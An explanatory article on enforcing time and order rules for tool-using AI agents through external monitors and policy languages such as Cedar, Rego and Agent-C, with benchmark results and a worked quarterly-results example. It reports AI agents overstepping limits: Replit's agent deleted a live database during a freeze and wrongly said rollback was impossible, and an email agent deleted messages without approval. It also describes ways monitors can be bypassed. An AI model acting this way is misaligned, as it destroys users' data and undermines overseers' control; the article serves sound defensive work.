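# Time and Sequence Rules in Permissions for AI Agents

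## What does ordinary access control decide, and what does it leave open?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, such as whether a nurse may open a patient's record or a clerk may pay an invoice. Sandhu and Samarati wrote in *Access Control* in 1994 that its purpose is to limit what legitimate users can do and what programs can do on their behalf. An AI agent is one such program, a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and choosing its next step from the results. Many of the rules people want an agent to follow concern time and order as well as identity. For example, a payment may need a second person's approval first, and a document may be confidential until a certain morning.

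### Agents, tool calls and monitors

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are programs outside the model that send email, query a database or move money. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the point where a system should decide what the agent may do, even if the call only reads data. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

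The agent acts on the world only through tool calls, so a monitor can check each call before the tool runs. A monitor is a program outside the agent that compares the proposed call with a policy, which is a set of written rules for allowing or denying actions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a monitor as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, with rules in a policy language named Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the monitor sits outside the agent because the model should not be relied on to enforce limits on its own plans. The model can make mistakes, and it can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a message or a tool result.

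A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written. *Agenra*, a 2026 paper on a policy language for agents, explicitly limits its guarantee to blocking calls that violate the installed policy. What a monitor can block therefore depends largely on which rules a policy can express.

### Principal, action and resource

An access request has three basic parts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal as the entity that the system grants permissions to and holds accountable. The action is what the principal wants to do, and the resource is what it wants to act on.

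AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of an online shop's agent that proposes to refund $450 on order 12345. The principal is the signed-in user, whose username is "refund-agent". The action is the refund tool's "process refund" operation, and the resource is the gateway, the server through which the agent reaches its tools. The request includes the order number and the amount as context. One policy permits this user to process refunds of less than $500, so the monitor allows the call, but it would deny the same call for $600.

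Authentication establishes who the principal is, while authorisation decides what the principal may do. Authentication is already awkward with agents, because a customer asks for something, a company has configured the agent, the agent picks the action, and a second agent may carry it out. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of principal, from the human user down to the tool itself. A valid password or token shows that the agent is who it claims to be, but not that anyone delegated this particular action.

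The most direct way to record permissions is a table with a row for each user, a column for each object, and the allowed operations in each cell. In a large organisation, this table is enormous and mostly empty. Administrators therefore often attach permissions to roles, such as "payroll clerk", and assign people to those roles, so that a promotion requires changing one assignment instead of hundreds of cells. A more general method uses attributes. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The rule also covers nurse practitioners who join the department later, without anyone having to edit it. A role is one attribute among many, and attributes can also describe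 the circumstances of the request, such as its location or the current time. The requester may be a program, provided it acts for a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation.

Two conventions deal with gaps and conflicts between rules. The first is to deny by default, so a request fails unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The reason for it is that people sometimes forget to write a rule. A forgotten permission stops someone's work, and that person complains. If requests were allowed by default, a forgotten prohibition would allow access that should be denied, and quite possibly nobody would notice.

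Under the second convention, which is common but not universal, a prohibition overrides a permission. In one AWS example, one policy permits refunds under $500 and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. A $100 refund on a four-month-old order matches both, and the monitor denies it, whichever rule it evaluates first. A compliance team can therefore add a prohibition without reading every permission, but it can also cancel a permission by accident. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for "Gold" customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the first rule never has any effect.

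The 90-day rule has a weakness that matters for any rule about time. The model supplies the order date as an argument of the tool call. If it gets the date wrong, the monitor checks that wrong date against the clock and may allow the refund. A customer's tier doesn't have this problem because it comes from a login token that the model cannot alter.

### The same two calls in a different order

Suppose the shop gives its agent a second tool, which checks whether a customer's returned goods have arrived at the warehouse. The policy permits the agent to check any order and to refund any amount under $500. On Monday the agent checks order 12345, learns that the parcel has arrived, and refunds $450. On Tuesday it refunds $450 on another order before checking, then learns that nothing has come back, so the shop has lost the money. The agent makes the same two kinds of call on both days, but in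 a different order, and the monitor allows all four calls because the policy permits each one.

A better limit on the amount would not have helped, because the policy is stateless, meaning it decides only from the current request and the attributes supplied with it. Its decision on a request r can be written d(r). To allow the right sequence for an order, in which the check comes before the refund, the policy must have d(check) = allow and d(refund) = allow. It then also allows the wrong sequence, in which the refund comes first, because the refund request is identical in both. Changing d(refund) to deny blocks both sequences. A stateful policy also takes the history h, the recorded sequence of earlier requests, results and errors. Its decision is d(h, r), so it can deny the refund when h is empty and allow it when h contains a positive answer from the warehouse for that order.

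A stateless policy can still get both sequences right if the shop's database has a "goods received" field that the monitor can read as an attribute. But another program then has to track the earlier events and summarize them in that field, and someone has to foresee that the rule will need it.

AWS considers it an advantage that identical requests always get the same decision, because auditors can rely on that. But the rules teams ask for tend to depend on earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a news report on a newer AWS policy language, gives three such rules, which require an agent to get approval before acting, stay under a running total, and stop contacting outsiders after touching confidential data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation local if it is visible in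 the proposed call, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, and cumulative if it is visible only together with what came before. Highlighting the recipient is enough to expose the local violation to a human reviewer, but a reviewer who sees only Tuesday's refund request has no reason to object to it.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, take a narrower view of what ordinary authorisation can decide. They hold that standard authorisation engines cannot determine whether a refund within the agent's limit still needs a manager's intervention or the customer's consent, or whether it falls in a seasonal blackout period. That goes too far for the blackout period, since the current date is the sort of attribute that Hu and colleagues include. The other two cases are harder, because the decision depends on whether the manager or customer has already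 agreed.

### Clock conditions and history conditions

A clock condition concerns the date or the time of day. In one example, AWS turns the sentence "Allow refunds only during business hours 9am to 5pm UTC" into a policy. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a file that people could open only on weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00, though the owner would have had to write a special program to enforce the restriction. The monitor needs a reliable clock to apply a clock condition, but it needs no memory. The policy remains stateless because the time arrives with the request like any other attribute.

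A history condition depends on what has already happened, so someone has to keep a record and decide how far back it goes. The record usually covers one session, a group of related actions whose history the monitor evaluates together. AWS's *Temporal policies* makes the same distinction between clock and history conditions. It also warns that, in AWS's service, the count toward a call limit resets to zero with each new session.

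AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains more than a dozen worked examples of history conditions. Most are variants or combinations of six types, shown here as rules for the refund agent.

| Type | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prior step | Refund only after the warehouse confirms the return | An earlier confirmation for the same order |
| Invalidation | A fraud report cancels the confirmation | No fraud report since the confirmation |
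| Expiry | A manager's approval lasts one hour | The time elapsed since the approval |
| Single use | One approval covers one refund | No completed refund since the approval |
| Count or running total | At most three refunds, or $3,000, in a day | The number or sum of refunds so far, with this one |
| Mutual exclusion | Refund an order or replace the goods, but not both | No replacement sent for the same order |

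To enforce a one-hour expiry, the monitor needs a clock and a record of the event that started the hour. Without that record, it can't calculate when the hour ends.

Small differences in how such rules are worded change what they allow. The earlier step usually has to concern the same thing as the later one. In AWS's version, an agent that has looked up one account may transfer money to that account and no other. Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether the earlier step has to succeed or only be requested, because a failed warehouse check is also a past event. Making two actions mutually exclusive takes two prohibitions, because each blocks only one order. AWS cautions that its counting condition cannot be used to check whether two events came from two people, so one manager who approves twice would satisfy a rule meant to require two managers.

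### An agent that prepares quarterly results

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has it reviewed and sends it to a designated recipient. They point out that by the time the assistant sends the report, the contact may have changed or the reviewer may have withdrawn the approval. Here, an approval is a recorded decision by an authorised reviewer that permits a particular action.

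A company's quarterly results make a stricter case of the same kind. Suppose that an agent can read the accounts, draft and edit the results announcement, submit it to a finance officer, share it with the auditors, publish it on the company's website and send email. It needs all of these tools for its job, so an ordinary policy would permit them all. The company wants six further rules:

1. The agent may publish only a version that a finance officer has approved, and that officer must not have written it.
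2. Any later edit cancels the approval.
3. An approval lasts 24 hours and serves one publication.
4. The auditors may see the figures after approval, and the public not before 07:00 on results day.
5. Nothing derived from unreleased figures may go to other outsiders.
6. The company must correct an error found after publication within an hour.

Rule 1 combines an ordinary role check (is this person a finance officer?) with a prior step (has this person approved this version?) and a comparison between two people (is the approver someone other than the writer?). The comparison enforces what Sandhu and Samarati call separation of duties, the principle that the person who prepares a paycheck, for example, should not also authorise it. An organisation can apply the principle statically, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or dynamically, by checking at the time of access that the two people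 differ. Rule 1 is dynamic, since an officer who wrote this quarter's announcement may approve next quarter's. The monitor therefore needs a record of who wrote each announcement.

Rule 2 is a strict invalidation because it applies even when the agent only fixes a comma. The agent may publish if the sequence is edit, approve, publish, but not if it is approve, edit, publish.

Under rule 3, an approval expires and can be used only once. The expiry and the release time in rule 4 together determine when the officer has to be at work. An approval given at 18:00 the day before results day is 13 hours old at 07:00 and still valid, but one given at 06:00 the day before is 25 hours old and has expired, so the agent has to ask again.

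Rule 4 is a staged release, which gives information to one audience after another as stated conditions are met. For the auditors the condition is a prior step, and for the public it is a clock condition. The approval is still needed, because the clock condition is met at 07:00 whether or not an officer has read the announcement. The clock condition also needs a time zone. AWS's service accepts only UTC in clock conditions, so in summer a company in London would have to write 07:00 local time as 06:00.

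Rule 5 concerns dependence, the relation between an action and the earlier messages or results that may have influenced it. An email telling a supplier to expect a much larger order could reveal how the quarter went without containing any figure from the accounts. Knowing that the agent read the accounts before it wrote the email doesn't establish dependence, since the email may have had nothing to do with them. Ordinary permissions do little to enforce the rule, because in most systems a user who is allowed to read data is also allowed to pass it on. Saltzer and Schroeder described the missing control as "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who must not give a client's income details to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found such systems rare and incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, labelled every output file with the highest classification among the data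 that went into it. Rule 5 needs a less permanent label, because its restriction ends when the company releases the figures.

Rule 6 is a duty to do something by a deadline. The hour starts when the error is discovered, which is a recorded event, but denying tool calls will not correct the error. The correction must also follow the other rules. After the agent edits the announcement, a finance officer who did not write the new version must approve it before the agent may publish it. If no such officer answers within the hour, the company will break either rule 1 or rule 6.

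## Is it enough to tell the agent the rule?

The company could write its six rules into the instructions that the agent receives with each task. This takes almost no effort, and plain English can express rules that are hard to turn into a formula. Including "do not publish before a finance officer has approved the announcement" makes the model less likely to propose publishing early. But if the model proposes it anyway, the publishing tool still runs. A monitor would let the tool run only if the history contained the approval.

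How much this matters depends on how often agents break instructions to wait or ask. Two well-known incidents show how such instructions can fail, and benchmarks give some idea of how often.

### Two agents with instructions to wait

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of an online community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). A "code and action freeze" was in effect, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), and SFist (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

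When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after some queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he then recovered the data himself.

It is clearer that nothing outside the model stopped the commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit responded by changing the software around the model, separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and beginning work on a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code.

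Ordinary access control could have enforced the freeze by having the monitor deny every change to the live database while a single attribute, "freeze on", was set. Lemkin's rule about permission, by contrast, is a history condition.

The second incident happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that handles inboxes and calendars. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction lost Yue's instruction, and the agent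 started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

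Better wording would not have helped Yue, because by then the model no longer had the instruction. She had even removed the instructions to be proactive that she could find. After the incident, the agent told her that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule, but a rule in memory is still text that the model has to read and follow. A monitor would store the rule outside the conversation, where compaction can't erase it. It would have to store the approvals there too, for the same reason.

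### Changing the odds or checking the path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains how instructions differ from enforcement in general. It describes an agent's work on a task as a path, a sequence of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. The same agent can take different paths on the same task because a language model's output is partly random. An instruction changes how likely each path is. Telling an agent never to send emails without approval makes unapproved emails less likely but not impossible.

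Small risks add up over a long task. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 99% of the time and a task has 100 opportunities to break it. If the lapses are independent, the agent has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing the task without a lapse.

A runtime policy instead evaluates the agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues write it as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s is the proposed next step, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the step would break the policy. For a rule requiring approval before external actions, π is 1 if s is an external action and P contains no approval, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control is the special case in which π depends only on who the agent is and what type of action it proposes. An instruction does not fit this definition because it does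 not evaluate the agent's steps.

The path P plays the same role as the history h in the earlier notation d(h, r). The shared record Σ is needed because some violations involve two agents. In one of the paper's examples, a bank keeps its advisory work separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the monitor can detect the breach only if it has both paths.

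To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that a step breaks at least one of them, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… . Scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give v = 0.6. The organisation chooses the levels of v at which the monitor allows a step, pauses it for a hint or a human decision, or blocks it. Kaptein and colleagues concede that many low scores can together block a step that no single policy would block, and that the scores are not yet real probabilities. Even the product of Kyvvu, the company where two of the authors work, treats them as severity ratings. For yes-or-no rules like the company's six, this makes no difference, because one broken rule makes v equal to 1.

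For rule 4, the monitor has to read the clock when the agent makes the call to publish, because an agent that starts preparing the announcement at 06:30 might try to publish it at 06:50 or at 07:10. The paper's treatment of clock conditions needs a correction here. It includes a rule that limits agents to certain operating hours, and says the monitor can check it before the task starts because it depends only on the agent.

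Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish enforced from voluntary compliance. If the agent is only supposed to consult the monitor, it can skip that step, and the rule is again just an instruction. Even an enforced check may fail if the agent can run its own code, because that code could reach a tool by a route the monitor doesn't cover. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much enforcement helps in practice.

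### Written rules and a second model as judge

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan.

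Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, and with them it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But we can learn little from these results about rules on the order of actions. For example, the rule that stops the agent from pouring water onto a laptop checks only the object under the mug, not the agent's earlier steps. A developer can write a check that searches earlier steps, but AgentSpec has no built-in way to express "before".

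DynaGuard is a second language model that reads a policy in English and checks whether the agent is complying with it. The policy can stay in English, but DynaGuard can misread a rule just as the agent can.

### How Agent-C checks a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of an agent's calls. It has two main types of rule. Whenever the agent makes one kind of call, a "before" rule requires it to have already made another kind, and an "after" rule requires it to make another kind later. Both types can also require the two calls to match, for example by concerning the same file.

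One of their test cases involves an online shop whose agent must identify a customer before it looks at an order. In simplified notation, the "before" rule is:

∀t ( read(t, o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( lookup(t′) ∧ result(t′) = owner(o) ) )

If call t reads order o, an earlier call t′ must have looked up a customer by email and returned the owner of o. Agent-C gets the owner from the shop's records through a function that the tool's developer supplies.

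A customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The check then works as follows:

1. The model proposes to read the order. Agent-C adds this call to the list of calls so far, which is empty, and translates the list and the rule into logical formulas.
2. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, looks for any way to continue the session that would satisfy the rule. There is none, because later calls can't add a lookup before the first call. Agent-C discards the proposed call, and the order tool never runs.
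3. The model generates another call, this time to look up Sofia by email. No rule forbids that, so the tool runs and returns her user ID.
4. The model proposes to read the order again. The list now contains a lookup whose result matches the order's owner, so Agent-C allows the call. If the order belonged to someone else, the formulas would conflict and Agent-C would discard the call.

When Kamath and colleagues ran the same case with DynaGuard, the agent read the order immediately and disclosed its details without identifying the customer.

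The solver treats "after" rules differently because the agent can still satisfy them later. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. The solver allows the agent to open a file, since the agent could still close it. If the agent then tries to finish with the file open, there is no way left to follow the rule. Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it can't make the agent close the file.

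When Agent-C rejects a call from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can delete the faulty part of the output and have the model continue from there. If the model is available only through a company's servers, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In both cases, it stops after a set number of attempts and leaves an error message for the model to read. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, both methods prevented every violation, but the model completed more retail tasks when Agent-C deleted only the faulty part (42.1% against 36.5%).

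Rule 1 of the quarterly results fits a "before" rule well, since a finance officer who did not write version v must approve it before the agent publishes it. Rule 2 is harder to express because each of Agent-C's rules about order relates only two calls, so it can't directly state that no edit came between an approval and a publication. The company can avoid this problem by giving every edit a new version number, so that an old approval no longer matches. An "after" rule can require a correction to follow an error report, as in rule 6, but it doesn't capture the one-hour deadline because the numbers t and t′ count calls, not minutes.

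### Results with and without enforcement

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. There are 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, each with a written policy for the agent. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They measured how often the agent followed the policy throughout a task, which they call conformance, and how often it both followed the policy and completed the task.

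Without enforcement, overall conformance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.7% for GPT-5 and 37.79% on average for three open-weight models. The open-weight average rose to 82.27% with AgentSpec and 73.8% with DynaGuard. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model, and task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

The overall conformance figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks. The table shows only the ordinary tasks. Qwen3-32B is the largest of the open-weight models.

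| Model | Enforcement | Shop: conformance | Shop: task success | Airline: conformance | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
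| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

With ordinary customers, Sonnet kept to the shop's policy in 93% of tasks, but in the adversarial shop tasks it did so in only 4 of 17. In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy in Sonnet's instructions ruled this out, but Sonnet tried it anyway. So besides disobeying or losing an instruction, an agent can abandon it when a customer argues against it. Sonnet and GPT-5 also each broke the policy in about 30% of ordinary airline tasks, so hostile customers are not the whole explanation.

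Blocking calls can raise task success because a task counts as a success only if the agent kept to the policy. When Agent-C rejects a forbidden call and the model finds a permitted one, a failure can become a success. In the shop, DynaGuard doubled Qwen3-32B's conformance but cut its task success from 25.5% to 9.6%, as one would expect of a judge that also blocks many permitted calls.

The comparison with AgentSpec is less conclusive. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules, so some of AgentSpec's shortfall in conformance may come from those rules and not from the AgentSpec language. AgentSpec also did slightly better than Agent-C on airline task success with Qwen3-32B. The team left AgentSpec and DynaGuard out of the Sonnet and GPT-5 tests on the grounds that neither can guarantee conformance.

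### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C's perfect score follows from its design. It runs a tool only if the solver finds the call compatible with the rules, and Kamath and colleagues prove that a session can't end normally with a rule broken. The score therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but not that the rules match what the shop wanted.

In two of the paper's examples, the formula differs from the written policy. The shop's policy lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and zip code, but the formula accepts only email. An agent that followed the policy by asking for a name and zip code would have the order blocked. A second policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula checks whether the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card", but not whether the card exists or whose it is, so a refund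 to a stranger's gift card would be allowed unless the refund tool checks this itself.

The monitor also depends on what enters the record. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's confirmation before the agent acts. To represent this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records that the customer has agreed. Because the agent calls this tool itself, it could record a confirmation without asking the customer. Agent-C also checks only tool calls, so an agent that obtained unreleased figures through permitted calls could still include them in its reply to a customer.

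### Compliance in newer models

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger models. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5, on sets of 43 to 57 tasks. The tasks come from *MANTRA* (2026), a system by the same researchers that turns a written manual into test tasks and automatically checks the agent's whole sequence of calls. Each agent attempted each task five times, and its score is the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts. This measure is strict because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

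| Task set | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR is a monitor that blocks calls and recommends what to do next. If a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. Its scores stay well below 100% partly because the agent must also finish the task. A language model translated the manuals into rules, and another interprets tool results written in plain English, so either model could introduce errors.

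On another benchmark, AgentOrca, some open-weight models do much better without help. Qwen3.6 scored 82% on banking tasks and 87% on healthcare tasks, while the older Llama 3.1 scored 0% on both. Newer models can therefore be far more compliant, though Qwen3.6 still failed more than a tenth of the tasks at least once. Anand and colleagues did not test the largest models, which may do even better.

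*One Step at a Time* (2026) cites less encouraging results from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, on which Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. This is weak evidence that compliance has got worse, since Opus and Sonnet are different lines of models and the scores measure completed tasks rather than compliance. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so it accepts some runs that broke the procedure.

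Many benchmarks mainly measure the outcome, so they can miss violations of rules about order. If an agent publishes correct quarterly figures without approval, the announcement looks the same as an approved one. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success". *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks the full sequence of calls, found that most violations involved the order of tools and that final-answer accuracy alone did not reveal these failures.

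Anand and colleagues' tests also suggest that a monitor shouldn't replace instructions. When a monitor blocked a call without giving advice, agents often kept repeating the call. On the Operations tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 51% alone, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The company should therefore still tell its agent all six rules. A monitor can stop the agent from publishing at 07:00 without an approval, but an agent that knows the rule can ask the finance officer for one the evening before.

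## What can today's access-control languages say about time and order?

The company may not need a new language for its six rules, because several established languages already express permissions. Cedar is the language behind AWS's monitor for agents, and Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* describes Rego as a general-purpose tool that also covers infrastructure, whereas AWS built Cedar for application permissions. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) comes from the standards body OASIS. ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), began as a way to license digital media and is now also used for data-sharing contracts. OAuth is a protocol, not a policy language. It provides the token that an app presents when someone has let it read their calendar in another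 app.

All five can handle a date or an expiry time. But their decision engines don't record what an agent has done, so rules about order depend on another program to supply that history.

| Language | Input to a decision | Where the time comes from | Duties, and who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Principal, action, resource, their attributes and a context record | The application sends it | None |
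| Rego | Any structured data | A built-in function | None defined, but a policy can return instructions to the application |
| XACML | Attributes of the subject, action, resource and environment | The request, or else the surrounding software | Obligations, for the enforcing software |
| ODRL | A request, the policies and a "state of the world" | The request or the state of the world | Duties, for a named person or organisation |
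| OAuth | A token with scopes or more detailed permissions | The token's expiry time | None |

### Cedar and the approvedVersion attribute

A Cedar policy can test the attributes of the principal and the resource, and also the context, a record that the application sends with each request. Cedar has no clock, so the application has to include the current time in the context. The Cedar project's 2024 proposal for a date and time type leaves out a function for reading the time because two calls to it within one policy could return different values, so even `currentTime() == currentTime()` might be false.

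Suppose that results day is 22 July 2027 and that the company is in London, where 07:00 is then 06:00 UTC. This Cedar policy covers rules 1 to 3 and the public release in rule 4:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"results-agent",
  action == Action::"publish",
  resource is Announcement
)
when {
  context.now >= datetime("2027-07-22T06:00:00Z") &&
  context.approvedVersion == resource.version &&
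  context.approver in Role::"finance-officer" &&
  !resource.authors.contains(context.approver) &&
  context.now.durationSince(context.approvedAt) <= duration("24h") &&
  !context.approvalUsed
};
```

The first condition is the release time. The Cedar language also accepts 07:00 with an offset of +0100, but it has no table of time zones, so someone has to remember that London is on summer time. The remaining conditions use facts about the past that the application has stored. The usual workaround for rules about order works as follows:

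1. A finance officer approves version 7 of the announcement. The application stores the version number, the officer's identity and the time.
2. The agent corrects a comma, and the application saves the result as version 8.
3. The agent calls the publishing tool. The application adds the stored approval to the context, with `approvedVersion` set to 7, and asks Cedar for a decision.
4. Cedar compares 7 with 8 and finds that the policy doesn't apply. No other policy permits the call, so the monitor denies it.

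A second policy for the auditors would require the approval but not the release time. For rule 5, the application could pass in an attribute such as `containsUnreleasedFigures`, but another program would have to work out its value for every email. Cedar can't express rule 6, because it only allows or denies requests.

### What the workaround moves out of the policy

An edit cancels an approval because the application gives every edit a new version number, not because of anything in the Cedar policy. If a programmer decided that formatting changes don't need a new number, the agent could break rule 2 even though Cedar evaluated the policy correctly each time.

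The policy also becomes harder to audit. An auditor can see that two numbers must match, but has to read the application's code to learn when it stores approvals and whether it deletes withdrawn ones. Cedar's developers made a similar criticism of their own earlier advice about time. Before Cedar had a date type, applications could send the time as a count of seconds, but policies couldn't calculate the hour of the day from that because Cedar had no division. The developers suggested that applications send an attribute such as `isWorkingHours`. In their 2024 proposal, they say this approach makes the logic difficult to audit, and that an application can't easily predict which attributes policy writers will need.

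The application's code must also be correct in ways that the policy can't check. If the agent makes two publishing calls at almost the same time, the application may read `approvalUsed` as false for both before it records either publication. Cedar would then allow both publications on a single approval.

A missing attribute can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the company writes the rule. If the application omits `approvedVersion`, the policy above produces an error and grants nothing. But suppose the company had instead permitted publication in general and prohibited versions that don't match. Cedar skips a prohibition that produces an error, according to the project's design documents, so the agent could publish without any approval.

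The model must not be able to supply the attribute either. If `approvedVersion` were an argument of the publishing tool, as the order date is in the refund example, the agent could fill in whatever number the policy required.

The company can keep more of the logic in Cedar by sending the times of events. Suppose the context contains the times of the latest approval, edit and publication. The policy can then state rule 2 and the single-use part of rule 3 directly:

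`context.approvedAt > context.lastEditedAt && context.approvedAt > context.lastPublishedAt`

An auditor can read this condition without knowing how the application numbers versions. The condition works because these rules depend only on the latest event of each kind. Cedar has no loops, so the application would have to search the events itself for a rule such as "two different officers must have approved since the last edit".

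### Rego can search a list of events

Rego can do this kind of search. The application sends a list of everything that has happened to the announcement, in order, and the policy looks for a valid approval:

```rego
package results

default allow := false

release := time.parse_rfc3339_ns("2027-07-22T07:00:00+01:00")

allow if {
    input.action == "publish"
    now := time.now_ns()
    now >= release
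    some i, e in input.history
    e.type == "approve"
    e.role == "finance_officer"
    not e.by in input.authors
    now - e.time <= time.parse_duration_ns("24h")
    not cancelled(i)
}

cancelled(i) if {
    some j, e in input.history
    j > i
    e.type in {"edit", "publish"}
}
```

The policy checks the list for an approval at some position i, and `cancelled(i)` is true if an edit or a publication comes later. This enforces rule 2 and the single-use part of rule 3 without a version number or an `approvalUsed` flag.

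This puts the ordering logic back in the policy, but the application still has to store the events, keep them in order and send all of them. If it loses the record of an edit, the policy will accept an approval that should have lapsed. If it omits the list of authors, an officer could approve their own text, because the Rego line `not e.by in input.authors` succeeds when `input.authors` doesn't exist. The search also takes longer as the list of events grows.

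Rego policies can read the current time without the problem that worried Cedar's developers, because `time.now_ns` returns the same value throughout one evaluation, according to Open Policy Agent's documentation. Rego's time functions also accept named time zones such as "America/New_York", so a rule that applies at 07:00 local time every quarter can adjust for daylight saving time.

For rule 5, a Rego policy could block every email to outsiders between the agent's first look at the accounts and the release. This would stop the leak to the supplier, but also stop the agent from booking a meeting room at a hotel. For rule 6, a policy could return an instruction such as "correct by 10:40" along with its decision. Open Policy Agent does not interpret the instruction, so the application has to recognise and act on it.

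### XACML obligations

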